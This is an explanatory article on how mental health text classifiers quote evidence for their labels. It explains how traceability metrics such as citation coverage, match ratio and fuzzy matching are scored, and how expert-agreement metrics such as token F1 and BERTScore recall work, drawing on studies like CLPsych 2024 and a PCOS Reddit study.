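# Quoted evidence in mental health text classifiers: how citation coverage and phrase matching are scored, and whether cited spans justify predictions

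## What it means for a classifier to quote its evidence

A mental health text classifier is a program that labels a person's mental state based on something they have written or said. The input may be a single social media post, years of posts by one user, or an interview transcript. The label comes from a fixed list, such as depression or no depression, several levels of suicide risk, or a severity from 0 to 3 for each symptom on a questionnaire. Most current classifiers are language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Researchers usually present them as screening aids rather than replacements for a clinician.

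A clinician who receives only a label must read the whole source text to check it. Some classifiers therefore also have to quote phrases from the text that supposedly justify each label.

The IEEE BigData 2026 Cup, a public competition on suicide risk, is a typical case. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (Feng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the task given to entrants. A system receives a post from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum, and assigns one of four levels: Indicator (no explicit mention of suicide), Ideation (explicit suicidal expression without a plan), Behavior (suicidal expression with self-harm or a plan) or Attempt (a recent or past attempt). It must also extract the phrases that support that level and identify which of 24 risk and protective factors the post shows. The labelled data contain 1,635 posts by 153 users and 1,833 evidence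 phrases, but more than a third of the posts have no evidence phrase.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers train a classifier on reference labels, the recorded answers for each text, and score its predictions against them. Many papers call these "gold labels" or "ground truth", which makes them sound more certain than they are. A reference label's meaning depends on who produced it and what information that person used.

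The Cup's labels come from people who read the posts. *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025) introduced the underlying collection, for which three trained researchers in psychology and computer science annotated 2,515 posts and settled disagreements by discussion. They took their four risk levels from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), an 18-item clinical instrument. According to the systematic review *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, its four sections cover the severity of suicidal thoughts (from 1, a wish to be dead, to 5, intent with a plan), their intensity, behavior, and the lethality of any attempt. A clinician using the scale can ask follow-up questions, but the annotators had only the posts. They still agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 for the risk levels (0 is chance agreement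 and 1 is perfect), as the Cup's organisers, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), report in *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup*.

Depression labels often come instead from the person's own answers to a questionnaire. The Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II) covers 21 symptoms, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 63. *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (2025) gives the usual bands: minimal up to 9, mild from 10, moderate from 19 and severe from 30. eRisk, a long-running series of shared research tasks, pairs users' Reddit histories with their BDI-II answers and asks systems to infer the answers from the posts. The shorter PHQ-8 scores how often eight symptoms have bothered the respondent over the last two weeks, also from 0 to 3 each, and a total of 10 is the usual screening cutoff. *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* cites a meta-analysis that compared this cutoff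 with diagnostic interviews and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 0.86. At that cutoff, the questionnaire misses about one in seven people with major depression and flags about one in seven people without it.

DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of interviews in which an animated character called Ellie asks the questions, takes its labels from PHQ-8 scores. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) points out that these are self-report screening scores, not diagnoses. The scores also don't describe the transcript. *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an interview with a recorded label for sleep problems in which nobody discussed sleep. The label may be right about the person, but the transcript contains nothing to quote as evidence for it.

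Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) collected ten datasets for *MentalLaMA*. Three had only "weak supervision", meaning that the labels came from an indirect signal, such as the forum a post belonged to, rather than from anyone's judgment of the post.

### Tokens, spans and fine-tuning

Take an invented post: "I have not slept properly for weeks. My sister says she feels hopeless. I still enjoy my work."

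A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. If each word counts as one token, the post has 18 tokens. A span is a continuous stretch of the source, so "not slept properly for weeks" is the span from token 3 to token 7. A quoted phrase is whatever the model puts in quotation marks as evidence, and it may not match any span.

The reason lies in how such models learn. A language model comes to the task already trained on a vast amount of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small set of examples of the task itself, each pairing a post with the correct answer. Feng and colleagues, for instance, froze the original weights of their models and trained a small number of added ones. Write q for the instruction together with the post, and a₁ to aₙ for the tokens of the correct answer. Training then lowers the quantity

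−(1/n) Σ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability, given the tokens before it. If the correct answer contains a quotation, the model learns to produce the quotation in the same way as it learns everything else, one probable token after another. Nothing in the formula looks the phrase up in the post. A model that met "I feel worthless" in dozens of training answers may well rate those words as probable after "depression: yes", whatever the post in front of it contains.

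### Three ways of obtaining evidence

The most direct way for a classifier to quote its evidence is to write the quotes in the same output as the label. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023), in *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, fine-tuned several models to do this. For a post with a symptom, each training answer was the word "positive" followed by one or more passages copied from the post, each preceded by the marker "explanation:". Posts without a symptom got only a label, on the grounds that a negative answer has no useful evidence to quote. Prasad and McRoy (2026), in *When PCOS Meets Eating Disorders*, trained small models to write labels and quotes together in much the same way.

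Because the model writes the quote itself, it can miscopy the source. In the 2024 shared task of CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, teams' models sometimes invented text or corrected users' typing errors. According to *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024), most teams added a step that aligned the output with the original post, and some used formal grammars to restrict what the model could write.

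A second approach leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a separate method to find the words that influenced it. LIME, one of the best known, removes words at random, records how the classifier's score changes, and fits a simple model whose weights rank the words. SHAP divides the score among the words by averaging what each one adds across many combinations. Some researchers instead use attention weights, the numbers inside a model that control how much each token draws on the others, though whether these explain anything has long been disputed. All three methods can only highlight words in the input, so none can produce an invented phrase.

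Many recent systems resemble this second approach but don't measure influence. They train another model to find evidence, using phrases that annotators marked. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) uses taggers that label every word of a post as inside or outside a justifying span. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) describes a system that picks from a list of candidate spans, each stored with its exact character positions, which guarantees that every quote is verbatim. In *Beyond Risk Prediction* (2026), a small classifier sorts phrases found near suicide-related words, and a fixed rule deletes all evidence whenever the predicted risk level is Indicator. These systems learn which words an annotator would mark, but they have no access to which words influenced the risk model's prediction.

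Even when a system writes its own quotes, they may come from different models than the ones that made the prediction. Feng and colleagues averaged the outputs of ten fine-tuned models to get the risk level, but took the phrases from five other models, keeping a phrase when at least two of the five produced it.

The third way reverses the order, so a selector first picks out some of the text and the classifier then receives only that. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) introduced the standard version. A generator, gen, chooses a few words from the input x, and an encoder, enc, makes the prediction from them. The two train together so that enc(gen(x)) is close to enc(x), while a penalty keeps the selection short. Training doesn't require labels showing which words are right. On the invented post, if the selector passed on only "not slept properly for weeks", the classifier would not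 receive the mentions of the sister or the enjoyable work.

Strict versions of this are rare in mental health. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026) presents a close relative, SREE, built for the eRisk data. A language model extracts the shortest first-person span for each BDI-II symptom, and the system discards any span that does not occur word for word in its source post, ignoring differences of case, spacing and quotation marks. It then picks at most 20 representative spans per symptom. The model decides whether these describe the user's own state, and scores the symptom unless it finds that they do not. This check was needed because in one post the extractor had filed "they get really violent" under the user's agitation, when the user was describing children at the clinic where they worked. But SREE gives the model each span together with its whole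 source post, so the scoring step can still read the words that the selector left out. The score can therefore depend on text outside the selected spans, which the 2016 design was meant to prevent.

### From free-text explanations to required quotations

Classifiers have only recently been required to quote their evidence. When chatbots arrived, researchers tended to ask them for reasons in their own words. In *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer yes or no to whether a poster was likely to suffer from a condition and then explain its reasoning step by step. Human raters scored 163 explanations from ChatGPT and an older model for fluency, reliability and completeness. They found that ChatGPT's explanations came close to human quality, but the study also reported inaccurate reasoning and answers that changed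 with small changes to the prompt.

MentaLLaMA, the family of open models that Yang, Xie and colleagues released the same year, built on that result. Experts are expensive, so they wrote only 350 of the about 105,000 training explanations, and ChatGPT wrote the rest. The prompts to ChatGPT included the reference label, which kept the explanations in line with the labels but also meant that ChatGPT was justifying an answer it had already been given. MentaLLaMA learned to write the same kind of explanation, which may quote the post or only paraphrase it. A program that searches the post for matching text can do little to check a paraphrase.

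Bao and colleagues chose extracts over free text partly because they could measure how far an extract overlaps with the passages that annotators marked. CLPsych also chose extracts in 2024. Chim and colleagues objected that step-by-step explanations paraphrase the source and can carry flawed reasoning, so they asked entrants to highlight phrases in the posts themselves, with a written summary as a second task. Two graduate students in clinical psychology marked the reference phrases for 125 users. The organisers supplied each user's risk level in advance, so the systems did not have to classify anyone. A prompt from that year, reprinted in *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models* (2024), also includes the risk level, along with instructions to list original phrases "without modification" and to select as many as possible that relate to suicide "even a little". Such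 instructions will increase the number of quotes whether or not the extra ones are good evidence.

By 2026, a single task could require both a label and quotes. The first two editions of the IEEE BigData Cup had asked only for a risk level. For the third, Li and colleagues announced that entrants would also return suicide-related expressions, "verbatim or closely paraphrased". When the competition ran, the phrases had to come from the original post, and they made up 30% of the final score. In *EDA* (Fu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a system for video recordings goes further by noting whether each transcript passage it cites concerns the speaker's present experience, the past, a denial or somebody else.

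Exact quotation is still uncommon in the wider field. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on language models that support their text with evidence. Three quarters of the papers dealt with citing a source, and 13% with quoting one.

### Four questions about one answer

Suppose a classifier reads the invented post about sleep, the sister and work. It answers "depression: yes" and quotes three phrases: "not slept properly for weeks", "feels hopeless" and "I feel worthless". The sleep phrase is in the post and bears on depression. "Feels hopeless" is also in the post, but it describes the sister. "I feel worthless" does not appear in the post.

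A quote is traceable if it appears in the source text. A program can check this by comparing strings of characters, without knowing anything about depression. The difficulty is deciding what should count as a match when a model changes a word, drops a comma or joins two passages.

Expert agreement, which much of the literature calls plausibility, is whether a trained person, such as a clinician, would highlight the same evidence in the post. Measuring it requires people who agree on where the evidence begins and ends, and they may have little to guide them. Shelat and colleagues note that the Cup's codebook defines each of the 24 factors in prose but does not specify which words justify a risk level.

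A quoted span supports a label only if its words justify that conclusion, which requires them to be about the right person and period as well as the right topic. Suppose someone writes that they have slept badly for weeks and that they still enjoy their work, and a model labels the post "depression: yes" but quotes only the sentence about sleep. Weeks of bad sleep are a symptom of depression, but they may not be enough to justify the label in someone who still enjoys their work. A reader who saw only the quote would not know that the post mentioned this.

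Cited text is faithful if the prediction depended on it. The model might instead have answered yes because of the word "hopeless", regardless of whose hopelessness it was, and added the sleep phrase because training answers usually contain something similar. Or it might answer yes to nearly every post that mentions a bad week. Reading the post more carefully cannot establish faithfulness, so researchers have to change the model's input, for example by deleting the quoted words and running the model again.

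## The view that quotes must be traceable to the source

Of the three phrases in the invented answer, "I feel worthless" is the easiest to fault, because anyone can search the post and see that the writer never said it. Experts may disagree about whether weeks of bad sleep point to depression, but hardly about whether a phrase occurs in a post. People who put traceability first want every phrase a classifier quotes as evidence to at least appear in the post.

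*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the fullest recent cases for traceable quotes, although the systems it tests answer clinical questions from heart disease and diabetes guidelines rather than classify mental health text. It argues that clinicians are short of time, so many won't search for the relevant sentence when a citation points to a whole guideline, or even to a section of one. If the answer contains the exact words, they can compare claim and quote on the spot. Exact quotes should save at least as much time in mental health, where the source may be a long interview or years of posts. The depression system of Fu and colleagues is instructed to take each quotation from a numbered segment of the transcript and include that segment's number, so readers can find the context.

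A second argument is that a program can catch invented quotes. It can check every quote a classifier produces, get the same result each time, and delete any that aren't in the source before anyone reads them. Judging whether a quote supports a claim is much harder to automate. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to do this, then had two people label 70 cases to check its judgments.

The check also works without expert highlights. Schreieder and colleagues advise researchers to score citations for correctness only where annotators have marked the correct evidence. Where they haven't, researchers can still compare the output with the source. This matters in mental health, where expert annotation is expensive and most posts will never get any.

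A traceable quote does not necessarily support the claim it is attached to. One of the 14 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, claude-opus-5, attached a verbatim quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. Most of the rest had partial support. Traceability is the first of several checks in their scoring, and a claim without a verbatim quote is dropped before the judge considers support.

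### Prasad and McRoy's study

Prasad and McRoy applied this kind of scoring to mental health text in April 2026. They studied posts about polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal condition that often comes with weight gain and raises the risk of eating disorders. They collected 1,800 posts that mentioned PCOS from six Reddit forums on eating disorders and weight loss, then randomly sampled 1,000.

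Each post could have any combination of three labels. Body image distress applied to 22.4% of posts and disordered eating to 20.4%. The third label, metabolic and weight management challenges, applied to 37.6% and covered problems such as insulin resistance or failing to lose weight on a strict diet. About two in five posts had no label.

Two doctoral students in health informatics practised on 50 posts, then each annotated all 1,000 separately. For each label, they answered yes or no, explained why, and recorded direct quotes from the post as key evidence. Their agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, between 0.79 and 0.85. When the students disagreed, Prasad and McRoy counted the label as present because they preferred to flag too many posts rather than too few.

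They then fine-tuned three open models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They trained the models on 700 posts, used another 150 to decide when to stop training, and tested on the last 150. Gemma got all three labels right on 75.3% of the test posts, DeepSeek on 74.7% and Qwen on 72.0%. Most often, the models erred by flagging a problem where the annotators had found none. Of the 59 test posts that the annotators left unlabeled, each model gave at least one label to between 22.0% and 33.9%.

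The model was trained to reproduce the annotators' entire written answers, including the reasons and quotes, so training compared its quotes with the annotators' text rather than with the post. This penalized the model for perfectly copying a different sentence from the post and rewarded it for repeating any copying mistake an annotator made. Training therefore rewarded traceability only indirectly, because annotators usually copy correctly.

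### How the scoring works

Prasad and McRoy scored the quotes with an automated pipeline. It extracts every phrase that the model put in quotation marks and searches for each one in the original post by sequence matching, which looks for stretches of text that two strings share. For each match, it records where the span starts and ends, how many tokens it contains, and whether the match is exact or approximate. The pipeline doesn't use the annotators' own quotes, although every post has them.

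For the invented post, the model quoted three phrases. Two of them, "not slept properly for weeks" and "feels hopeless", occur in the post, so the pipeline counts two matched spans and calculates a match ratio of 2/3, or about 67%. The matched spans are five and two words long, so the mean span length is 3.5 words.

Citation coverage measures how much of the post the matched spans take up:

coverage = 100 × (tokens inside at least one matched span) / (all tokens in the post).

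Seven of the 18 words lie inside a span, so coverage is 38.9%. A word that falls inside two overlapping spans counts only once.

The last measure, count correlation, needs many posts. Let qᵢ be the number of quoted phrases for post i and mᵢ the number of matched spans, with q̄ and m̄ as their averages over all posts. The Pearson correlation is then

r = Σ(qᵢ − q̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(qᵢ − q̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²].

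The correlation is close to 1 if posts with more quoted phrases than average also have proportionately more matched spans, and close to 0 if the two counts have no linear relationship.

Prasad and McRoy give each measure a meaning. They read higher coverage as a sign that the model drew on more of the post, and a higher match ratio as a sign of fewer invented or misattributed quotes. Span length distinguishes brief key phrases of two to four tokens from longer passages of ten or more. A high count correlation, in their account, indicates that a model consistently cites evidence that a reader can verify. These are their results on the 150 test posts:

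| | Gemma-2-2B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one matched span | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Quoted phrases per post | 14.99 | 13.17 | 13.25 |
| Matched spans per post | 11.59 | 11.36 | 11.81 |
| Mean span length (words) | 7.8 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Citation coverage | 27.8% | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| Count correlation | above 0.62 | above 0.62 | above 0.62 |

Dividing the average number of spans by the average number of phrases gives a match ratio of about 77% for Gemma, 86% for DeepSeek and 89% for Qwen. The models rank in the reverse order on label accuracy, though with only three models that could easily be chance. All 150 posts had at least one match, so even a clinician who received a wrong label would have found real words from the post in the answer.

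Prasad and McRoy conclude from these figures that the models' citations "were accurately traceable to the source material", and that this supports the reliability of the justifications. They add that such transparency builds clinical trust, but acknowledge that no clinical experts formally validated the quality of the citations. The conclusion about accuracy relies heavily on the count correlation, which compares two totals and does not test whether any particular phrase was copied correctly.

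### What counts as a match

All of these numbers depend on the rule for deciding whether a phrase is in the post. The simplest rule is exact matching, which requires the quoted phrase to appear in the source character for character. It never accepts a string that isn't there, but it rejects a quote with a misplaced comma or capital letter, even though few readers would call such a quote invented.

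Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, measured how often models' quotes match their source in veterinary medicine. They had six models answer 67 questions from research articles and support each claim with an excerpt and its line numbers. For GPT-5.4, 80.2% of excerpts exactly matched the lines they cited, or 94.5% when the matching rule also allowed excerpts shortened with an ellipsis. A language model then sorted the remaining failures into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and inventions. It classed only 0.7% of GPT-5.4's excerpts as inventions. Mistral Small 4 did far worse, with 41.5% exact matches and 14.5% inventions, but most of its failures were still formatting differences or faithful paraphrases. The sorting was 89% accurate on a labelled sample.

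Normalised matching removes trivial differences before comparing the texts. Zhang and colleagues convert everything to lower case, treat curly and straight quotation marks as the same, collapse repeated spaces, and remove list bullets and reference markers. Normalisation made no difference for gemini-3.8-flash, whose quotes were all exact, but it raised the share of acceptable quotes from claude-haiku-4.5 by 23.9 percentage points. Some researchers also delete all punctuation, which carries a small risk that a question in a post, such as "I'm depressed?", will match the statement "I'm depressed".

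Models also shorten quotes with ellipses. Zhang and colleagues accept such a quote if its fragments all occur in the source in their original order. They ignore fragments of fewer than ten characters, as long as at least two others remain. This rule works well enough for guidelines, where the models rarely used ellipses, but it would be risky for personal writing. In the invented post, "I have not slept … feels hopeless" would pass, although it attributes the sister's hopelessness to the writer. "I have not slept … suicidal … feels hopeless" would also pass, because the program would ignore "suicidal", which has only eight characters.

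Fuzzy matching accepts anything that is similar enough. A common similarity score for two strings is

similarity = 2M / (a + b),

where a and b are the lengths of the strings and M is the number of characters that match in the same order. Identical strings score 1. The researcher has to choose a threshold, and also what to compare the quote with. The second choice can matter more than the first. The code in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026), a study of small models that answer questions from retrieved passages, compares each quote with an entire passage. It labels the quote "exact" at a score of 0.8 or more, "partial" from 0.5 and "inaccurate" below that. A perfect quote of length a from a passage of length b can score at most 2a / (a + b), since M can't exceed a. To reach 0.8 it must therefore make up at least two thirds of the passage. A perfect quote that makes up less than a third counts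 as inaccurate.

Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, avoid this problem with a partial ratio, which compares the quote with the most similar stretch of about the same length in the transcript, and they accept scores above 80 out of 100. The next table applies three rules to possible quotes from the invented post: exact matching, matching that ignores capitalization and punctuation, and a partial ratio above 80 that ignores capitalization.

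| Quoted phrase | True to the post? | Exact | Normalised | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not slept properly, for weeks" | Yes | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| "haven't slept properly for weeks" | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| "I have slept properly for weeks" | No | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| "slept properly for weeks" | No | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| "I feel worthless" | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |

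The fuzzy rule accepts "I have slept properly for weeks" with a score of about 87, even though the missing "not" reverses the meaning. Raising the threshold to 90 would exclude this quote and keep "haven't slept properly for weeks", which scores about 94. But no threshold will work in general, because a negation is only a few characters long, and omitting it lowers the score less as the quote gets longer. Every rule, including the stricter ones, accepts the equally misleading "slept properly for weeks" because it exactly copies four consecutive words from the post.

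Prasad and McRoy also accept approximate matches but don't state how similar a phrase has to be. Their published example suggests that a loose match is enough. A user describes gaining weight after a PCOS diagnosis and a course of antidepressants, even though they exercised and ate well. All three models correctly labelled the post as a metabolic challenge. DeepSeek quoted "Gaining weight despite efforts", which the pipeline matched to "gaining weight". The words "despite efforts" are the model's summary. Under the study's guidelines, that detail distinguishes a metabolic problem from ordinary weight gain, so the match confirms only the less important half of the phrase.

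Qwen quoted "need advice on how to drop this weight" from the same post, where the user had written "need advices on how I can drop this weight". The pipeline matched this near-copy to "on how", which could come from almost any post, and recorded "drop this weight" as a second span for the same phrase. Because one phrase can produce two spans, the match ratio is not quite the share of phrases that the pipeline found.

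### How accurately models copy

Matching rules would matter less if models copied text reliably. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) tested whether they do, on a task close to mental health classification. They gave 14 open models, none fine-tuned for the task, transcripts of podcasts and personal monologues and asked for the exact phrases that express the speaker's emotion. A phrase counted as invented if it did not appear in the transcript, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

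Three of the smaller models had high rates of invented phrases even when the input was a single sentence: 16.3% for Phi-4-mini, 15.2% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 12.3% for LLaMA-3.2-3B. The Qwen models generally had the lowest rates, but Qwen3-1.7B, one of the three models that Prasad and McRoy used, had a high rate when the input was five sentences long. Reddit posts are often longer than that. Fine-tuning may have improved the model's copying, but this result is a good reason to check.

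Sampath and colleagues also tested whether the models could copy up to ten simple sentences exactly. LLaMA-3.1-8B did so every time, and LLaMA-3.2-3B did so in 99% of cases. Both models can evidently copy a short text, and their mistakes appeared when they also had to decide what counted as evidence. Model size did not reliably predict copying accuracy, since Qwen3-0.6B made no mistakes in the copying test while the larger Qwen3-1.7B reproduced only 83.2% of the passages exactly.

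In a second version of the emotion task, the models had to write out the whole transcript and put markers around the emotional phrases. At most 5% of the marked phrases were invented. Some of that improvement may come from the choice of models, because Sampath and colleagues tested this version only on models with at least 14 billion parameters. The best model, Qwen3-32B, also matched the annotators' phrases less closely, with an overlap score of 0.553 when it marked phrases in place and 0.673 when it listed them, partly because any change to the transcript meant a score of zero.

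Loweimi and colleagues provide evidence from mental health, using recordings of 111 people in Scotland who spoke for a minute or two about their lives during the COVID-19 lockdown and filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale on the same day. Three models estimated each person's scores from a transcript and listed the keywords that had influenced the estimate. By the fuzzy rule, 93% to 95% of the keywords from Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B were in the transcript, compared with 77% to 81% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama often gave clinical labels instead of the speaker's words, such as "lack of motivation", which appears in the researchers' instructions as an example sign of depression. The check caught these labels without an expert having to read the transcripts, as its supporters promise.

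In the same study, different models listed largely different keywords for the same speaker. The average overlap between two models' lists was between 7% and 25%, even though their score estimates were often close. A clinician could trace nearly all of the evidence from Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B to the source and still be unable to tell which list better explained the score.

Newer and larger models rarely miscopy when the source is clean. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 11 of the 14 models quoted acceptably at least 94.5% of the time with only an instruction to do so. The exceptions were the lightweight models gpt-4.1-mini, claude-haiku-4.5 and glm-4.7-flash, at between 66% and 79%. Edited guidelines are probably easier to copy than Reddit posts, where a model may correct the spelling. Mental health researchers also have a reason to prefer small models, even though these are the most likely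 to invent quotes, because they can run them on their own computers without sending private posts to a company.

### Guaranteeing verbatim quotes

Developers can also make miscopying impossible. The crudest way is to let the model write freely and delete every quote that fails an exact or normalised match, as Manduru and Domeniconi do in SREE. This is reliable and takes little compute, but it also discards good evidence. For example, it would delete "Haven't slept properly for weeks", although the post says the same thing.

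In *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models*, Blanco-Cuaresma (2024) prevented the errors by using a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which outputs are possible. The task, from CLPsych 2024, was to find evidence for a known suicide risk level. Before the model chooses each token, the software removes every candidate that would break the rules. The rules required a list of strings in double quotation marks, each containing only words from the user's post in their original order. The method needed no fine-tuning and ran on an ordinary laptop with models of up to 7 billion parameters, taking about 15 seconds per post.

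A grammar that keeps the source's words in order but lets the model skip some of them would allow "I have not slept properly for weeks" to be quoted as "I have slept properly for weeks". Blanco-Cuaresma notes that the grammar used in the study did not stop a model from repeating a string or listing strings out of order, though neither happened in practice.

A strict grammar can also hide a problem. Suppose the grammar requires each quote to be an unbroken stretch of the invented post, and that without this rule the model would write "I feel worthless". After "I", the model can only write "have" or "still", because no other words follow "I" in the post. It may end up quoting "I still enjoy my work" as evidence of depression. The reader then sees a real quote that has little to do with what led the model to start quoting, instead of an invented one that would have shown that something was wrong.

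The alternative is for the system to select text rather than write it, for example from a list of candidate spans, as in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*. This does not necessarily make the evidence worse. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on questions about research papers, a field far from mental health. A small model (150 million parameters) that marked words in place scored 53.6 out of 100 for overlap with the passages that researchers had chosen, while the best large language model tested as an extractor scored 48.7.

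The grammar in Blanco-Cuaresma's entry guaranteed that every highlighted word came from the posts, but not that the entry would choose the same passages as experts. The CLPsych organisers compared each system's highlights with those of experts, and the entry came tenth out of 15 on recall, which measures how closely a system's highlights matched the meaning of the experts' highlights. Since the wording was guaranteed, its choice of passages must have lowered its score. It would have come third on a version of the measure that penalised systems for highlighting too much text.

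## The view that quotes must match what clinicians mark

A classifier that quoted "I still enjoy my work" from the invented post as evidence of depression would pass every traceability check, because the phrase appears there word for word, but no clinician would offer it as evidence. People who put expert agreement first consider accurate copying easy, and they judge a classifier by whether it quotes the phrases a trained reader would pick.

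Comparing quotes with a trained reader's highlights also reveals omissions. Suppose someone describes a bad week at length and mentions in half a sentence that they have bought pills. A classifier that quotes only the bad week has a match ratio of 100%. The omission shows up only if the trained reader has highlighted the half-sentence about the pills.

*A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data* (Kim, 2025) studies Reddit posts annotated by clinical psychology students, who marked some passages about crying, or about anger at a partner, as signs of healthy functioning. A reader without their training, or a program that looks for unhappy words, would probably count the same passages as distress.

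### Counting shared words

The simplest way to compare a model's quotes with an expert's highlights is to count the words they share. Suppose that an expert marks "have not slept properly for weeks" in the invented post. The model quoted "not slept properly for weeks" and "feels hopeless", as well as the invented "I feel worthless". Three measures are standard:

precision = shared tokens / tokens the model quoted

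recall = shared tokens / tokens the expert marked

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The model's two real phrases contain seven words and the expert's phrase contains six. They share five words, so precision is 5/7, or 0.71, and recall is 5/6, or 0.83. F1, which combines the two, is 0.77. Quoting the sister's hopelessness lowers precision, and leaving out "have" lowers recall. A model that quoted the whole post would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 6/18 and its F1 would be 0.50.

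"I feel worthless" has no position in the post, so it doesn't enter this calculation. If the researcher counted its three words as quoted tokens, F1 would fall to 0.63. An invented quote can therefore leave a token score unchanged, which is a good reason to check traceability separately.

Token F1 also treats all words alike. Leaving out "have" costs exactly as much as leaving out "not".

### The CLPsych 2024 task

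The 2024 CLPsych shared task did much to establish this style of scoring for mental health text. Chim and colleagues started from an existing collection in which experts had rated users' suicide risk from their posts on r/SuicideWatch. They excluded users rated as having no risk and selected 125 of the others, with 162 posts between them, giving priority to those at severe risk.

The two graduate students who marked the phrases had detailed guidelines based on the clinical literature. These covered the user's emotions, thoughts about suicide, plans and access to means, relationships, diagnoses and wider circumstances. A senior clinical psychologist supervised two rounds of training, in which the students annotated posts separately and then discussed where they disagreed. The competing teams received a similar list of things to look for and one worked example, but no training data.

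On the 13 cases that both students annotated, their agreement was 0.96 in relaxed F1, which counts two spans as a match if they share even one token. The students nearly always marked the same places, but they may have disagreed on where a phrase began and ended.

To score the systems, Chim and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares phrases by meaning instead of counting identical words. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that tokens with similar uses get similar vectors. For an expert phrase e and a system's phrase h, the recall version, R(e, h), pairs each token of e with the most similar token of h and averages the similarities. The precision version, P(e, h), does the same starting from the tokens of h. If E is the set of expert phrases for a user and H is the set of phrases the system highlighted, then

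recall = (1/|E|) Σ over e in E of the largest R(e, h) for any h in H

precision = (1/|H|) Σ over h in H of the largest P(e, h) for any e in E.

Recall is the average, across all expert phrases, of how much of each phrase its best-matching highlight covers. It was the main measure in the competition.

The weakness of this recall is that extra text costs nothing. It only matters whether each expert token has a close counterpart somewhere in a highlight, so a system can do well by highlighting nearly everything. Chim and colleagues therefore also reported a version that multiplies each user's recall by a length weight:

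w = (tokens the expert marked) / (tokens the system highlighted), if the system highlighted more than the expert; otherwise w = 1.

On the invented post, the model's seven real words against the expert's six give a weight of 0.86. Highlighting the whole post would give 0.33. The weight made a large difference to the results, as four of the 15 teams show:

| Team | Recall | Weighted recall | Precision |
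|---|---|---|---|
| SophiaADS | 0.944 | 0.489 | 0.906 |
| UZH_CLyp | 0.910 | 0.742 | 0.916 |
| MHNLP | 0.910 | 0.197 | 0.888 |
| SCALAR-NITK | 0.886 | 0.784 | 0.893 |

MHNLP and UZH_CLyp tied on recall, but MHNLP's score fell to 0.197 after weighting, which implies that it typically highlighted several times as much text as the annotators did. SophiaADS had the highest recall, with highlights probably about twice as long as the annotators'. SCALAR-NITK ranked twelfth on recall but had the best weighted score. A clinician who wants to save reading time would probably prefer SCALAR-NITK's highlights to SophiaADS's.

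Precision should have been lower for teams that quoted too much, but all 15 teams, including MHNLP, scored between 0.888 and 0.917. One likely reason for the narrow range is that BERTScore tends to give fairly high scores even to unrelated phrases, as long as both are ordinary English. Researchers can correct for this by rescaling the scores so that a typical unrelated pair gets about zero, as the CLPsych organisers did the following year.

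Because BERTScore compares meaning and does not check highlights against the post, a phrase that appears nowhere in the post can also score well if it resembles one that the expert marked. Most teams had aligned their highlights with the original posts before submitting them.

The larger limitation is that the systems were given the risk level and only had to find phrases supporting it. They did this by prompting a language model or, as two teams tried, by using SHAP to find influential words. A classifier in use must predict the risk level itself and will sometimes be wrong. It must then quote evidence for a label the experts rejected, and the experts' highlights can't be used to judge those quotes because they support a different label. Chim and colleagues cautioned that the task could not show that the evidence explained anyone's suicide risk.

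### Evidence without a label in CLPsych 2025

The next year's task, described in *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025), no longer gave systems a label to justify. Systems had to find passages that reflected a writer's "self-states", which are combinations of feelings, behavior, thoughts and desires active at a given moment, and sort those passages into adaptive and maladaptive. An adaptive self-state helps the person cope and function, while a maladaptive one makes this harder.

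Two master's students in clinical psychology annotated 437 posts from 40 users. For each element of a self-state, such as the writer's main emotion, they marked only the most salient span. A system might therefore quote a different phrase that was just as valid, so Tseriotou and colleagues dropped precision from the scoring. They also argued that missing important evidence does more harm than supplying too much. That is sensible for a system meant to catch danger, but less so for one meant to save a clinician from reading the whole post.

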